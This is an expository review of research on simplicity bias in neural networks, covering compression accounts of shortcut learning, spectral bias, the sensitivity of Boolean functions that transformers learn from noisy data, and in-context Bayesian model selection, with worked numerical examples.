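Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to state and is right 90% of the time. Each label then takes another 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 split. An exact rule takes 500 bits and leaves nothing more to state. With 100 examples, the shortcut gives a total of about 67 bits, far below 500. The totals are equal when 20 + 0.469N = 500, so the exact rule becomes the shorter description after about 1,020 examples. (Below about 38 examples, simply listing the labels at one bit each is shorter than using either rule, which corresponds to memorising them.)

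The switch from the shortcut to the exact rule comes later when the shortcut is more reliable. It comes at about 5,900 examples if the shortcut is right 99% of the time, and at about 42,000 if it is right 99.9% of the time. If the shortcut is right on every training example, the description that uses the exact rule stays 480 bits longer, however much similar data is added.

More data can even push a learner from a reliable rule to a shortcut. Suppose 15% of the training labels are wrong, so the 500-bit rule leaves 0.610 bits per label to encode. Suppose also that a 2,000-bit cue predicts every label, including the wrong ones, such as a mark that hospital software stamps on each scan according to the recorded diagnosis. The 500-bit rule gives the shortest description between about 1,280 and 2,460 examples. With more examples, the cue gives the shortest description, although it would be useless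 at a hospital without the software. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can therefore act as a form of regularisation.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test this account, Marty and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits in which they could control each feature. The task is to say whether the digit is five or more. Besides its shape, each digit has a colour (red or green), and each image has a watermark, which is a column of 32 black or white pixels along its right edge.

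Every image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, digits labelled "five or more" are red and the others are green, and in the second the colours are reversed. Colour and environment together therefore determine the label. Each environment has its own bank of random watermark patterns, so the watermark identifies the environment, but a network has to memorise the patterns in both banks to use it.

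For the ordinary shortcut problem, the researchers removed the watermarks and drew 75% of the images from one environment, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels and shape predicted all of them. For the opposite problem, they balanced the environments, which made colour useless by itself. They also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. Each environment had 50 watermarks, and a network that learned all 100 could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

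Computing the best compression requires L(p), but it is not obvious how many bits it takes to state a network's rule. Marty and colleagues used prequential coding, which avoids sending the weights. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, coding each block with the predictions of a network trained on all the earlier blocks. The receiver can train an identical network at every stage, so the labels are enough to reproduce the final rule. L(p) is the total log-loss from coding the blocks minus the final network's log-loss on the same labels. In an invented example, if the loss is 1 bit per label on the first 64 labels, 0.5 on the next 64, 0.25 on the next 128 and 0.1 from then on, L(p) is 64 × 0.9 + 64 × 0.4 + 128 × 0.15, or about 102 bits.

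They did this separately for each feature, after shuffling the others so that only that feature predicted the label. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since recognizing a digit's shape roughly takes fewer bits than recognizing it fully. For each N, the optimal compressor is the candidate with the lowest total.

They then trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on datasets of different sizes. To find out which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. In the shortcut problem, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when there was more data. In the watermark problem, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data the networks relied on the watermark instead. Networks switched from colour to shape with less data when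 colour was less reliable, and they needed more data to switch from shape to the watermark when the bank of watermarks was larger.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. The networks switched gradually, but the compressor switched all at once because none of its candidates could combine features from before and after the switch.

The dataset size at which the network switches also indicates how steep its simplicity bias is. Minimising the two-part total is equivalent to choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight under a prior that halves with each extra bit. A network with a preference half as steep would switch at half the dataset size, or about 510 examples instead of 1,020 in the first example above. The correlation would be the same, but the observed points also lie close to the line of exact agreement, which suggests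 that halving per bit is roughly the right rate.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the code lengths come from the same kind of network whose behaviour they predict. A rule counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that the code length depends on the learner. Their result shows that learning curves for separate features predict which feature will win when they compete. That isn't trivial, but it doesn't show that networks prefer short programs in any ordinary programming language. The experiments also cover only one small architecture on toy images, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

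The dependence on the learner suggests a role for pretraining. Marty and colleagues propose, but did not test, that a pretrained network already contains some of the structure that a reliable rule needs, so encoding the rule takes fewer additional bits. If pretraining cut the exact rule in the first example from 500 bits to 100, the switch would come after about 170 examples.

### Which features networks learn first

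Earlier research mainly judged how easy something is to learn by how early it appears in training. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) attributes this tendency, known as spectral bias, to the vanishingly small part of weight space that produces high frequencies. This resembles the explanation for why random networks favour simple Boolean functions.

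The order does not seem to depend on plain gradient descent, since *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) also reports it for quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS. It describes the bias as a serious obstacle for networks that solve differential equations, because the solutions can contain a wide range of frequencies.

Classifiers need a different measure. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's information about the labels could be explained by a simpler model. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they used shallower convolutional networks as the simpler models. Their results supported the conjecture that, early in training, a simple model explains nearly everything the network has learned, and that increasingly complex models are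 needed later. The network also retained what the simpler models explained, even after it began to overfit. They left open the right measure of complexity and suggested that it may depend on the data, the architecture and the initial weights.

Later theory describes this process in more detail. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proves that SGD learns the target function one part at a time, for a class of functions and two-layer networks trained under technical assumptions. Training slows near a saddle point of the loss (a flat place that isn't a minimum), escapes as the network learns another part of the target, and slows again near the next saddle point.

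Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that the order in which a network learns features depends on the optimiser. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, rescales each update so that it is equally large in every direction the gradient contains. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

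One experiment compared SGD and Muon on MNIST digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was dim, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did and reached a higher best accuracy on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. A single pixel is simpler than a handwritten shape by almost any definition, so SGD's reliance on the digit must have had more to do with the strength of the signal. The order in which features are learned can therefore reflect how prominent they are in the input as well as how complex the rule is.

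### When the simplest feature crowds out the rest

Once a network has learned a simple feature that predicts the training labels well, the gradients become very small and drive little further learning. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to test whether networks still learn other features after that.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, because a single threshold separates the two classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. One dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the linear feature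 across examples reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features left it unchanged. A wider network behaved the same way with 249 slab features.

They also found this with images. Each image paired an MNIST zero with a car, or an MNIST one with a truck. Four standard architectures relied only on the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

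These results agree with the compression account, because a complex feature has no advantage when a simple one already predicts everything. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it. They made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and paired it with 7-slab features that still predicted every label. The networks again relied only on the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data. The training set was large enough for the networks to learn the slab features perfectly when the linear one was absent, and a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't change the outcome.

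This need not contradict Marty and colleagues. With the linear feature, the label of each uninformative example takes one bit to encode, which averages only 0.1 bits per label across the dataset. Suppose a network needs 20,000 examples to learn the slabs and loses about one bit per label until then. Under prequential coding, learning the slabs takes about 20,000 bits, so the switch would come only after about 200,000 examples. A dataset can therefore be large enough for a network to learn a complex feature in isolation, but still far too small for that feature to shorten the total code. Repeating the experiment with much larger training sets would test this explanation.

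In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, without relying on hand-built features. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, if some groups are more complex for the model than others.

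Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, made a small network use the vehicles in Shah and colleagues' images. After each round of training, he took the three strongest directions in every weight matrix and prevented the next network from using them. Swapping the digits made nearly every prediction wrong in early rounds, while swapping the vehicles produced error rates above 70% in later ones. But errors on ordinary validation images also rose, and the method failed on larger networks. Switching to Muon without blocking any directions didn't help. Even if an optimizer learns features at equal speed in a linear model, it evidently won't always make a real network use a much harder feature, perhaps because learning the digits removes most of the loss before the vehicles become useful.

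### Reweighting the training data

Another approach is to change the data so the shortcut fits it less well. In the first example, the shortcut is wrong on 10% of examples. If each of these appears twice, the shortcut is wrong on about 18% of the enlarged dataset and leaves 0.684 bits per label. The exact rule then wins after about 640 distinct examples instead of 1,020. The copies contain no new information, but each adds to the training loss just as a new example would.

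Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, applied this idea to language models. They started from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. They proved that, in a simplified attention model, SAM spreads early training time more evenly across features than gradient descent does, which they interpret as a weaker simplicity bias. But a version of SAM for language models took over six times as long as AdamW, a standard optimiser, and used about twice the memory, so they tried to get a similar effect by repeating hard examples.

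To sort easy examples from hard ones, they briefly trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 mathematics problems with answers. They recorded its loss on every example at five points during the first third of a pass through the data, then clustered these trajectories into two groups. They treated the group whose loss fell early as easy and the group with the higher average loss, about 38% of the data, as hard. They then added extra copies of the hard examples before fine-tuning larger models.

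Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all four models they tested:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With hard examples repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Phi2-2.7B | 56.5% | 58.0% |

The headline figure of "up to 18%" is a relative improvement and comes from Gemma's gain of 3.2 points. In repeated runs, Phi-2 gained 1.5 points when it sorted the examples itself but only 0.8 when Pythia sorted them. Some individual scores fell, including Phi-2's score on the DeepMind benchmark, which dropped from 60.2% to 58.0%.

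The gains depend on which examples are repeated, not just on the extra training steps. On Qwen and Llama, repeating the same number of random examples left average accuracy almost unchanged, and repeating easy ones lowered it by about 1.5 points. It is less clear whether the gains come from a weaker simplicity bias, because Gangavarapu and colleagues measured the language models' accuracy but not which features the models used. An example can have a high loss because it needs a complex rule, because its topic is rare, or because its answer is long and hard to predict. Shuffling individual features, as Shah and colleagues did, could separate these explanations, but it requires data whose features are known in advance.

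## Transformers learning Boolean rules from noisy data

In most of the shortcut examples, the exact rule fitted the training data better than the shortcut, so enough data would favour it. But if some input bits are wrong, a simpler rule may predict the labels better than the rule that produced them, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the evidence for the simpler rule.

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks to learn Boolean functions from noisy inputs. They drew a clean string of bits at random, computed its label with a fixed rule, and flipped each input bit independently with probability p. The networks trained on the noisy strings paired with the labels of the clean ones, and were then tested on labeling clean strings. The researchers compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads a sequence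 one item at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. Transformers instead use a mechanism called attention, which lets each position draw on many others at once.

The transformers often recovered the true rule when it was the parity of a few bits or the majority of an odd number of bits. They mostly failed to recover randomly chosen rules, even though they predicted the noisy data nearly as well as possible.

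### How flipped bits favour less sensitive rules

The parity of three bits changes when any one bit flips, so its average sensitivity is 3. The majority of three bits doesn't change when one bit of 000 or 111 flips, but for each of the other six inputs, two of the three flips change it. Its average sensitivity is therefore 6 × 2/8, or 1.5.

Now suppose each bit flips with probability 0.1. If we write bits as +1 and −1, the correlation between a bit and its noisy version is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Parity is then the product of the bits, and the flips are independent, so the correlation between the clean parity and the noisy parity is 0.8³, or 0.512. The two agree 75.6% of the time. The majority is a sum of such products:

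$$\mathrm{Maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \tfrac12\, x_1x_2x_3.$$

Each term contributes its squared coefficient, which is ¼ here, multiplied by 0.8 once for each bit in the term. The total is 3 × ¼ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.512 = 0.728, so the clean and noisy majorities agree 86.4% of the time. Every Boolean function has such an expansion, called its Fourier expansion, and noise weakens the terms with many bits the most.

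Noise makes parity's labels harder to predict than majority's, but the parity of the noisy string is still the best guess, because an even number of flips is always more likely than an odd number. Majority on an odd number of bits is also the best predictor of its own labels, given the noisy string. Nir Weinberger and Ofer Shayevitz, who studied such functions in 2018, call them self-predicting.

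Most rules don't have this property. For example, suppose the rule is "output 1 only if all three bits are 1" and each bit flips with probability 0.25. A noisy 111 came from a clean 111 with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so the better guess for it is 0. Always answering 0 is wrong on 12.5% of the noisy examples, while the true rule is wrong on 14.5%. The constant answer also has a sensitivity of 0, compared with 0.75 for the true rule. With a flip probability of 0.1, the true rule is wrong on only 6.8% of examples and beats the constant answer.

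Peters and colleagues show that this happens on average for random functions. A random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2. For large n, the best predictor of its labels from noisy inputs has an average sensitivity of about

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right),$$

which is 0.43n when p is 0.1 and 0.30n when p is 0.25. They found no exception among several million random functions of five to eight bits. Exceptions do exist, and they constructed one from a weighted vote of six bits.

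### Earlier comparisons of transformers and LSTMs

There was good reason to expect transformers to prefer the less sensitive rule. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues asked why transformers did so well in practice when LSTMs matched or beat them on nearly all the artificial languages researchers had tried.

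The researchers first drew random weights, much as in the experiments on random networks, and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions on 20-bit strings. With weights spread evenly between −10 and 10, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With the smaller weights that practitioners use to start training, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both, but the transformers reached zero error with less sensitive functions.

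The difference was largest for rules that depend on a few bits of a long string. Given 30,000 examples of the parity of four bits out of 40, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted every training label but stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings. When the rule was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised, but transformers struggled even to fit the training data. In the four-bit task, transformers still reached perfect accuracy on clean test data when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

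As Bhattamishra and colleagues point out, a preference for low sensitivity doesn't directly explain this success. A lookup table that memorised the 30,000 labels and answered 0 for the other trillion or so strings would have an average sensitivity of almost zero, compared with 4 for the parity rule. A learner that only minimised average sensitivity would therefore choose the table, so something else must lead transformers to prefer the parity rule. Bhattamishra and colleagues also report two results that don't fit their hypothesis. Transformers did no better than LSTMs on versions of these tasks with strings of varying length, and they didn't consistently learn less sensitive functions on two datasets of film reviews.

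Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues later extended the sensitivity measure beyond Boolean inputs and used it to track progress during grokking. They also studied how low sensitivity protects a trained transformer from noise in its test inputs. If each bit flips with probability p, a function's output changes with probability at most p times its average sensitivity. For the majority of three bits and 10% flips, this limit is 15%, and the actual probability is 13.6%. But robustness to noise at test time doesn't imply that a network can learn the right rule from noisy training data.

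Transformers can represent parity but rarely learn it. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin argued in 2024 that this is because weights that compute a highly sensitive function of a long input sit in a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights ruins the solution. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, so one flipped bit in a string of N typically changes the result by only about 1/N. Layer normalisation can magnify such small changes by dividing a layer's values by their spread when that spread is close to zero, but keeping the spread that small requires very precise weights.

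In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that, on a long input, a small random change to the weights will very probably remove the magnification. They also prove that the weight settings that compute parity correctly, with a fixed margin of confidence at every length, have zero volume, so a random draw of weights will almost never produce one.

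### Which rules the transformers recovered

For each rule and flip rate in their first experiment, Peters and colleagues trained 300 LSTMs and 300 transformers with varied sizes and learning rates. They tested majorities of five bits out of 20, five out of 40 and three out of 50, with 2,000 training examples. Both kinds of network learned these rules reliably from clean inputs. With modest noise, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM and came close to the highest accuracy the noisy inputs allowed. The parity of four bits out of 20 was harder, and many networks of both kinds failed to learn it. Some transformers still learned it from noisy inputs, but almost no LSTMs did.

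Parity and odd majority are favourable cases because the best predictor on noisy inputs is the true rule. The second experiment used 3,200 random rules, each depending on five to seven of ten bits, with flip rates of up to 30%. Transformers recovered a rule only when the rule's error on noisy data and its sensitivity were both close to those of the best predictor. This usually held at flip rates below about 10%, where the true rule and the best predictor tended to be identical. At higher rates, the transformers typically came close to the best possible accuracy on new noisy data, with little overfitting, but gave wrong answers on clean data.

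This failure doesn't require a simplicity bias. Any learner that minimises its error on noisy data will learn the best predictor instead of the true rule whenever the two differ. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are hard to separate, because the gap in error and the gap in sensitivity grew together across their random rules.

The test also scores only yes-or-no answers, although the networks were trained to produce probabilities. In the example with three bits and 25% flips, a noisy 111 has the label 1 in 42% of cases, compared with 14% for a string with two ones. Someone who knew the flip rate could work out the true rule from these frequencies. A network that learned the exact probabilities would therefore have captured both the rule and the noise, even though its best guess would always be 0. A useful follow-up would be to check whether the transformers that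 failed had learned these probabilities.

### A trap for a simplicity bias

To separate sensitivity from accuracy, Peters and colleagues searched for a rule that was almost as good as the best predictor on noisy data but much more sensitive. They chose one that depends on eight of the 14 bits and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of the eight are 1. The flip rate was 20%.

At this noise rate, a noisy string with two ones came from a clean string with three or four ones about 52% of the time. The best predictor on noisy data, the trap, therefore outputs 1 for two, three or four ones. Its average sensitivity is about 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the true rule, because fewer single-bit flips change its output. The trap is right on 62.4% of noisy examples and the true rule on 62.0%. On clean data, the trap is wrong on every string with two ones, which make up 11% of all inputs.

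The training set had 10,000 examples, of which about 1,090 should contain exactly two ones among the relevant bits. On average, about 566 of those would have the label 1 and 528 the label 0. This difference is small, so the data favour the trap only weakly, and the learner's bias should matter a great deal.

The transformers moved towards the trap. The LSTMs also missed the true rule, but did so by memorising the training data. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the transformers' loss that rewarded sensitivity, and most of these networks ended up much closer to the true rule, with some learning it. (The paper's abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the term as defined penalises low sensitivity.)

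This is the paper's best evidence that a preference for low sensitivity contributes to the failure, because adding the extra term changed the outcome while the data stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the preference is the main cause. The trap still fits slightly better in expectation, and the LSTMs don't show what a learner without the bias would do, since they overfitted. The remedy also worked only in a narrow range of strengths, and someone who didn't already know the rule would have no obvious way to find that range.

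The extra term didn't help when the true rule fit the noisy data clearly worse than the best predictor did. Peters and colleagues tested the majority of four bits out of 30, counting ties as 1, with a 32% bit-flip rate. The best predictor outputs 0 only when all four noisy bits are 0. It is wrong on 29.8% of noisy examples, compared with 32.0% for the true rule. Transformers failed to learn the true rule at many strengths of the extra term.

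These flip rates are high, and real errors are rarely independent across bits. If flips on different bits are strongly correlated, the best predictor can be more sensitive than the true rule. Peters and colleagues suggest that noisy text could also keep language models from learning exact rules, such as those of arithmetic, but they didn't test this.

### Problems with average sensitivity

An average can hide which inputs are sensitive. Kövér and colleagues instead use the full sensitivity profile, which counts how many inputs have each level of sensitivity. They prove that a random transformer will almost surely compute a function with many inputs of sensitivity 0, once the inputs are long enough. Such functions aren't common enough to explain this result, since a function chosen uniformly at random has at least one input of sensitivity 0 only about 63% of the time.

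The theorem rules out a function that copies the first bit of a long string. Its average sensitivity is only 1, but that is because every input has a sensitivity of exactly 1 and none has 0. The theorem doesn't rule out the majority of N bits, even though its average sensitivity grows with the square root of N, because most inputs are far enough from a tie to have a sensitivity of 0.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose a different replacement. Noise stability measures how well a function's output survives noise applied to all its inputs at once, whereas sensitivity changes one input at a time. For Boolean functions it is the correlation calculated above, 0.512 for the parity of three bits and 0.728 for their majority. The three measures rank even simple rules differently:

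| Rule | Average sensitivity | Noise stability at 10% flips | Inputs with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Majority of 3 bits | 1.5 | 0.73 | 25% |
| Parity of 3 bits | 3 | 0.51 | 0% |
| Majority of 101 bits | 8.0 | 0.59 | 84% |

The majority of 101 bits is the most complex of these rules when measured by average sensitivity, but it is simpler than the parity of three bits when measured by noise stability.

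Kövér and colleagues confirm that, in practice, transformers learn both majority and the first-bit rule at moderate lengths. Their theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit while the network stays the same size. It also assumes layer normalisation without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. They show that when this constant is included, a fixed transformer can't recognise any non-constant function with a fixed margin at every length. Such results help explain why parity is hard, but they are a poor guide to which rules a network will learn from 40-bit strings.

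Haris and colleagues base their case partly on language models. They measured how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) in a 256-token text influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, and found that only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. A standard theorem based on average sensitivity allows up to 1,024 such tokens. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of any total. The concentration is still striking, since five such tokens out of 256 would account for at least half of the influence.

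A better argument for noise stability is that it gives tighter limits on how much a model's output depends on interactions among many tokens. For interactions of 15 or more tokens, the limit from noise stability was lower than the one from sensitivity by a factor of two to ten in all four models tested.

Haris and colleagues also added a reward for noise stability to the training loss. On addition modulo 113, this reduced the number of steps before the network generalised by 27%, from about 4,500 to 3,300, although each step required an extra pass through the network. They report a similar speed-up on sparse parities with some wrong labels. Favouring simpler functions therefore helped in these experiments, whereas Peters and colleagues had to favour more complex ones. The two results are compatible because flipped inputs can change which rule predicts best, while wrong labels don't change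 it as long as most labels are right.

### Transformers compared with simpler networks

The comparisons with LSTMs do not show whether resistance to noise is specific to transformers. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks, on computing the parity of half the bits in a string when some training labels were wrong. For parity on uniformly random strings, wrong labels are equivalent to flipped input bits. With a four-bit parity, for example, flipping each bit with probability 0.1 has the same effect as making 29.5% of the labels wrong.

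Transformers were again more robust to noise than MLPs, which often memorised the wrong labels. But MLPs did better on parities of more bits and improved steadily with more data. Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that transformers were robust to wrong labels but did worse as the number of relevant bits grew.

With training fixed at 10,000 steps, more data could make the transformers less accurate. On noiseless 18-bit strings, they reached 75.7% test accuracy with 8,000 training examples but only 50.1% with 80,000. Training accuracy with 80,000 examples was also about 50%, so the transformers had failed to learn in 10,000 steps rather than overfitted. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformers reached 100% accuracy with 80,000 examples.

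Results from transformers complicate the compression account of shortcuts, in which more data favours the more accurate rule. Paren combined five simple parities that were each right 60% of the time with a longer one that was always right. MLPs did better when every batch contained new examples than when they trained on a fixed set of 8,000. Transformers often did worse with new examples, even after 100,000 steps. A network can therefore take too long to find a rule even when that rule gives the shortest description of the data.

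The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs at the same width setting. They also used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which the MLPs did not. Both techniques discourage memorisation, so they may account for some of the transformers' resistance to noise. Training MLPs with the same regularisation would help show how much.

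## Choosing between simple and complex explanations within a prompt

In the experiments so far, simplicity bias affected which function a network's weights learned to compute. A trained transformer can also choose between rules without changing its weights, by learning from the examples in its prompt. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by training transformers on a simple and a complex class of tasks. The complex class can reproduce anything the simple class generates, so simple data can never rule it out. Yet when a prompt came from the simple class, the transformers predicted as a model of the simple class would. Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule and the mixture of tasks in training, without assuming a separate preference for simple rules.

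### Markov chains and linear regression

The first testbed uses Markov chains, which are random sequences whose next symbol depends only on the last few. The next symbol's probabilities depend on the last symbol in an order-1 chain and on the last three in an order-3 chain. Deora and colleagues used three symbols, so an order-1 chain has three rows of probabilities, one for each possible last symbol, and an order-3 chain has 27. An order-3 chain whose rows depend only on the last symbol is also an order-1 chain. For each training sequence, they picked one of the two orders with equal probability, drew every row at random, and generated 300 symbols. Each sequence came from a new chain, so the transformer had to estimate the probabilities from the prompt.

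The transformer's output shows which order it has inferred. Suppose a prompt of zeros and ones ends in 01, and earlier in the prompt, 0 followed 60% of all ones but 70% of the ones that came after a zero. A model that gives 0 a probability of 60% is using order-1 statistics, and one that gives it 70% is using order-2 statistics. Deora and colleagues measured how far the outputs were from each set of statistics using KL divergence (the average extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct). After enough training, the outputs were closest to order-1 statistics on order-1 prompts and to order-3 statistics on order-3 prompts. A transformer trained on orders 1 and 2 also used the right statistics for each.

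The second testbed is linear regression without noise. In the complex class, each label is a weighted sum of d inputs with random weights. In the simple class, the weights on the second half of the inputs are zero. Suppose d is 20 and a prompt from the simple class has 15 examples. These are enough to determine the ten non-zero weights but not a full set of 20, so standard least squares on all 20 inputs uses the solution with the smallest norm. Both solutions fit all 15 labels but generally disagree on a new input. The transformers' answers were much closer to the ten-weight solution.

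The regression training started with low-dimensional problems and gradually added dimensions. This curriculum might have favoured the simple solution, but a transformer trained without it developed the same preference, only much later.

### The cost of free parameters

The Bayesian explanation assumes that a well-trained transformer predicts like the best possible predictor for its training distribution. There was already evidence for this, since Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, had found a close match across many families of functions and at all prompt lengths. For a prompt X, the best predictor averages the predictions for each order s, weighted by that order's posterior probability:

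$$p(x \mid X) = \sum_s p(s \mid X)\; p(x \mid X, s).$$

Both orders are equally common in training, so the posterior odds depend only on the marginal likelihoods p(X|s). Here p(X|s) is the probability of the prompt X averaged over all chains of order s, weighted by how often each chain appears in training.

This averaging penalises free parameters. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and 64 flips give 32 heads. The best-fitting bias, one half, gives the observed sequence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴. The average over all biases is about 2^(−66.7), so the penalty for not knowing the bias is 2.7 bits. With n flips, only biases within roughly 1/√n of the observed frequency fit well, and their share of the prior is proportional to 1/√n. The penalty is therefore half of log₂ n plus a constant, and it grows by one bit each time the number of flips quadruples.

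For a class with k free parameters and a long prompt of T symbols, this gives

$$-\log_2 p(X \mid s) \;\approx\; \text{log-loss of the best-fitting chain} + \frac{k}{2}\log_2 T.$$

This approximation is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, and the resulting preference is called the Bayesian Occam's razor. A binary order-1 chain has two free parameters and an order-2 chain has four. At T = 256 each parameter adds a 4-bit penalty, so the order-2 class's penalty is 8 bits larger, which corresponds to odds of 256 to 1.

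The actual odds are much lower because the formula leaves out constants and the larger class always fits a little better. If every transition probability is one half, each order-1 context occurs about 128 times and each order-2 context about 64 times. With these counts, the larger class's extra penalty falls from 8 bits to about 4.4. Its two extra parameters also fit chance fluctuations, which offsets about 1.4 bits of that penalty on average. This leaves 3 bits, or odds of 8 to 1.

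The correction is even larger in the experiment with three symbols. An order-3 chain has 54 free parameters and an order-1 chain has six, so the formula gives a difference of almost 200 bits for 300 symbols. But each order-3 context occurs only about 11 times. For a chain with equal transition probabilities, the exact difference is somewhat under 20 bits. That still gives odds of more than 100,000 to 1, so the Bayesian explanation holds, although the approximation overstates its strength.

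When the data come from the complex class, its better fit eventually outweighs its penalty, as happened with the exact rule and the shortcut, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of T. If order-2 statistics save 0.05 bits per symbol in the binary example, they offset the extra log₂ T bits after about 140 symbols. In the regression task, the switch to the complex class is immediate because no set of ten weights can exactly fit more than ten labels from that class.

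The complex class loses in this calculation because it spreads its probability over many more possible sequences. An order-3 chain can imitate an order-1 chain only if the nine rows that share a last symbol are identical, and random draws almost never come close to that. The calculation does not use program length.

This kind of simplicity can conflict with program length. Suppose the order-3 training sequences had come from 16 fixed chains. Specifying one of them would take 4 bits, although writing out its probabilities takes 54 numbers. An order-1 chain with newly drawn probabilities carries a penalty of about 12 bits in a 300-symbol prompt, even by the exact calculation. If both fitted a prompt equally well, the Bayesian predictor would favour the fixed order-3 chain, even though it needs a longer program unless the reference machine already has the 16 chains built in.

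### How the preference depends on the training tasks

If the preference comes from the training mixture, it should disappear when training contains only complex tasks. Deora and colleagues trained transformers on order-3 chains alone and then gave them order-1 prompts. The outputs stayed closest to order-3 statistics and did not match order-1 statistics. Training on only the complex regression tasks gave a similar result. This control is the most informative in the paper because a general preference for the simplest adequate rule should have appeared here too.

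Changing the proportions of the mixture had a less clear-cut effect. Varying the share of order-1 sequences from 10% to 90% moved the prior odds on order 1 from 1:9 to 9:1. That is about 3 bits in either direction, which should hardly matter in a 300-symbol prompt. The transformers did learn order-1 statistics even when order-1 sequences were rare. But when those sequences were very common, the transformers learned order-3 statistics slowly or not at all, and tended to use order-1 statistics for everything, though larger batches helped. This failure has more to do with what the network learned in training than with Bayesian updating on the prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers a way to combine the two by treating pretraining as a trade-off between the loss and the complexity of whole prediction strategies. In that account, a simplicity bias acts during training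 as well as within the prompt.

Network size also mattered. A six-layer transformer with an embedding dimension of 30 (it represents each symbol as a vector of 30 numbers) learned order-1 statistics but not order-3 statistics. All the larger versions learned both, generally with less training. LSTMs needed much more capacity than transformers to choose the right order consistently.

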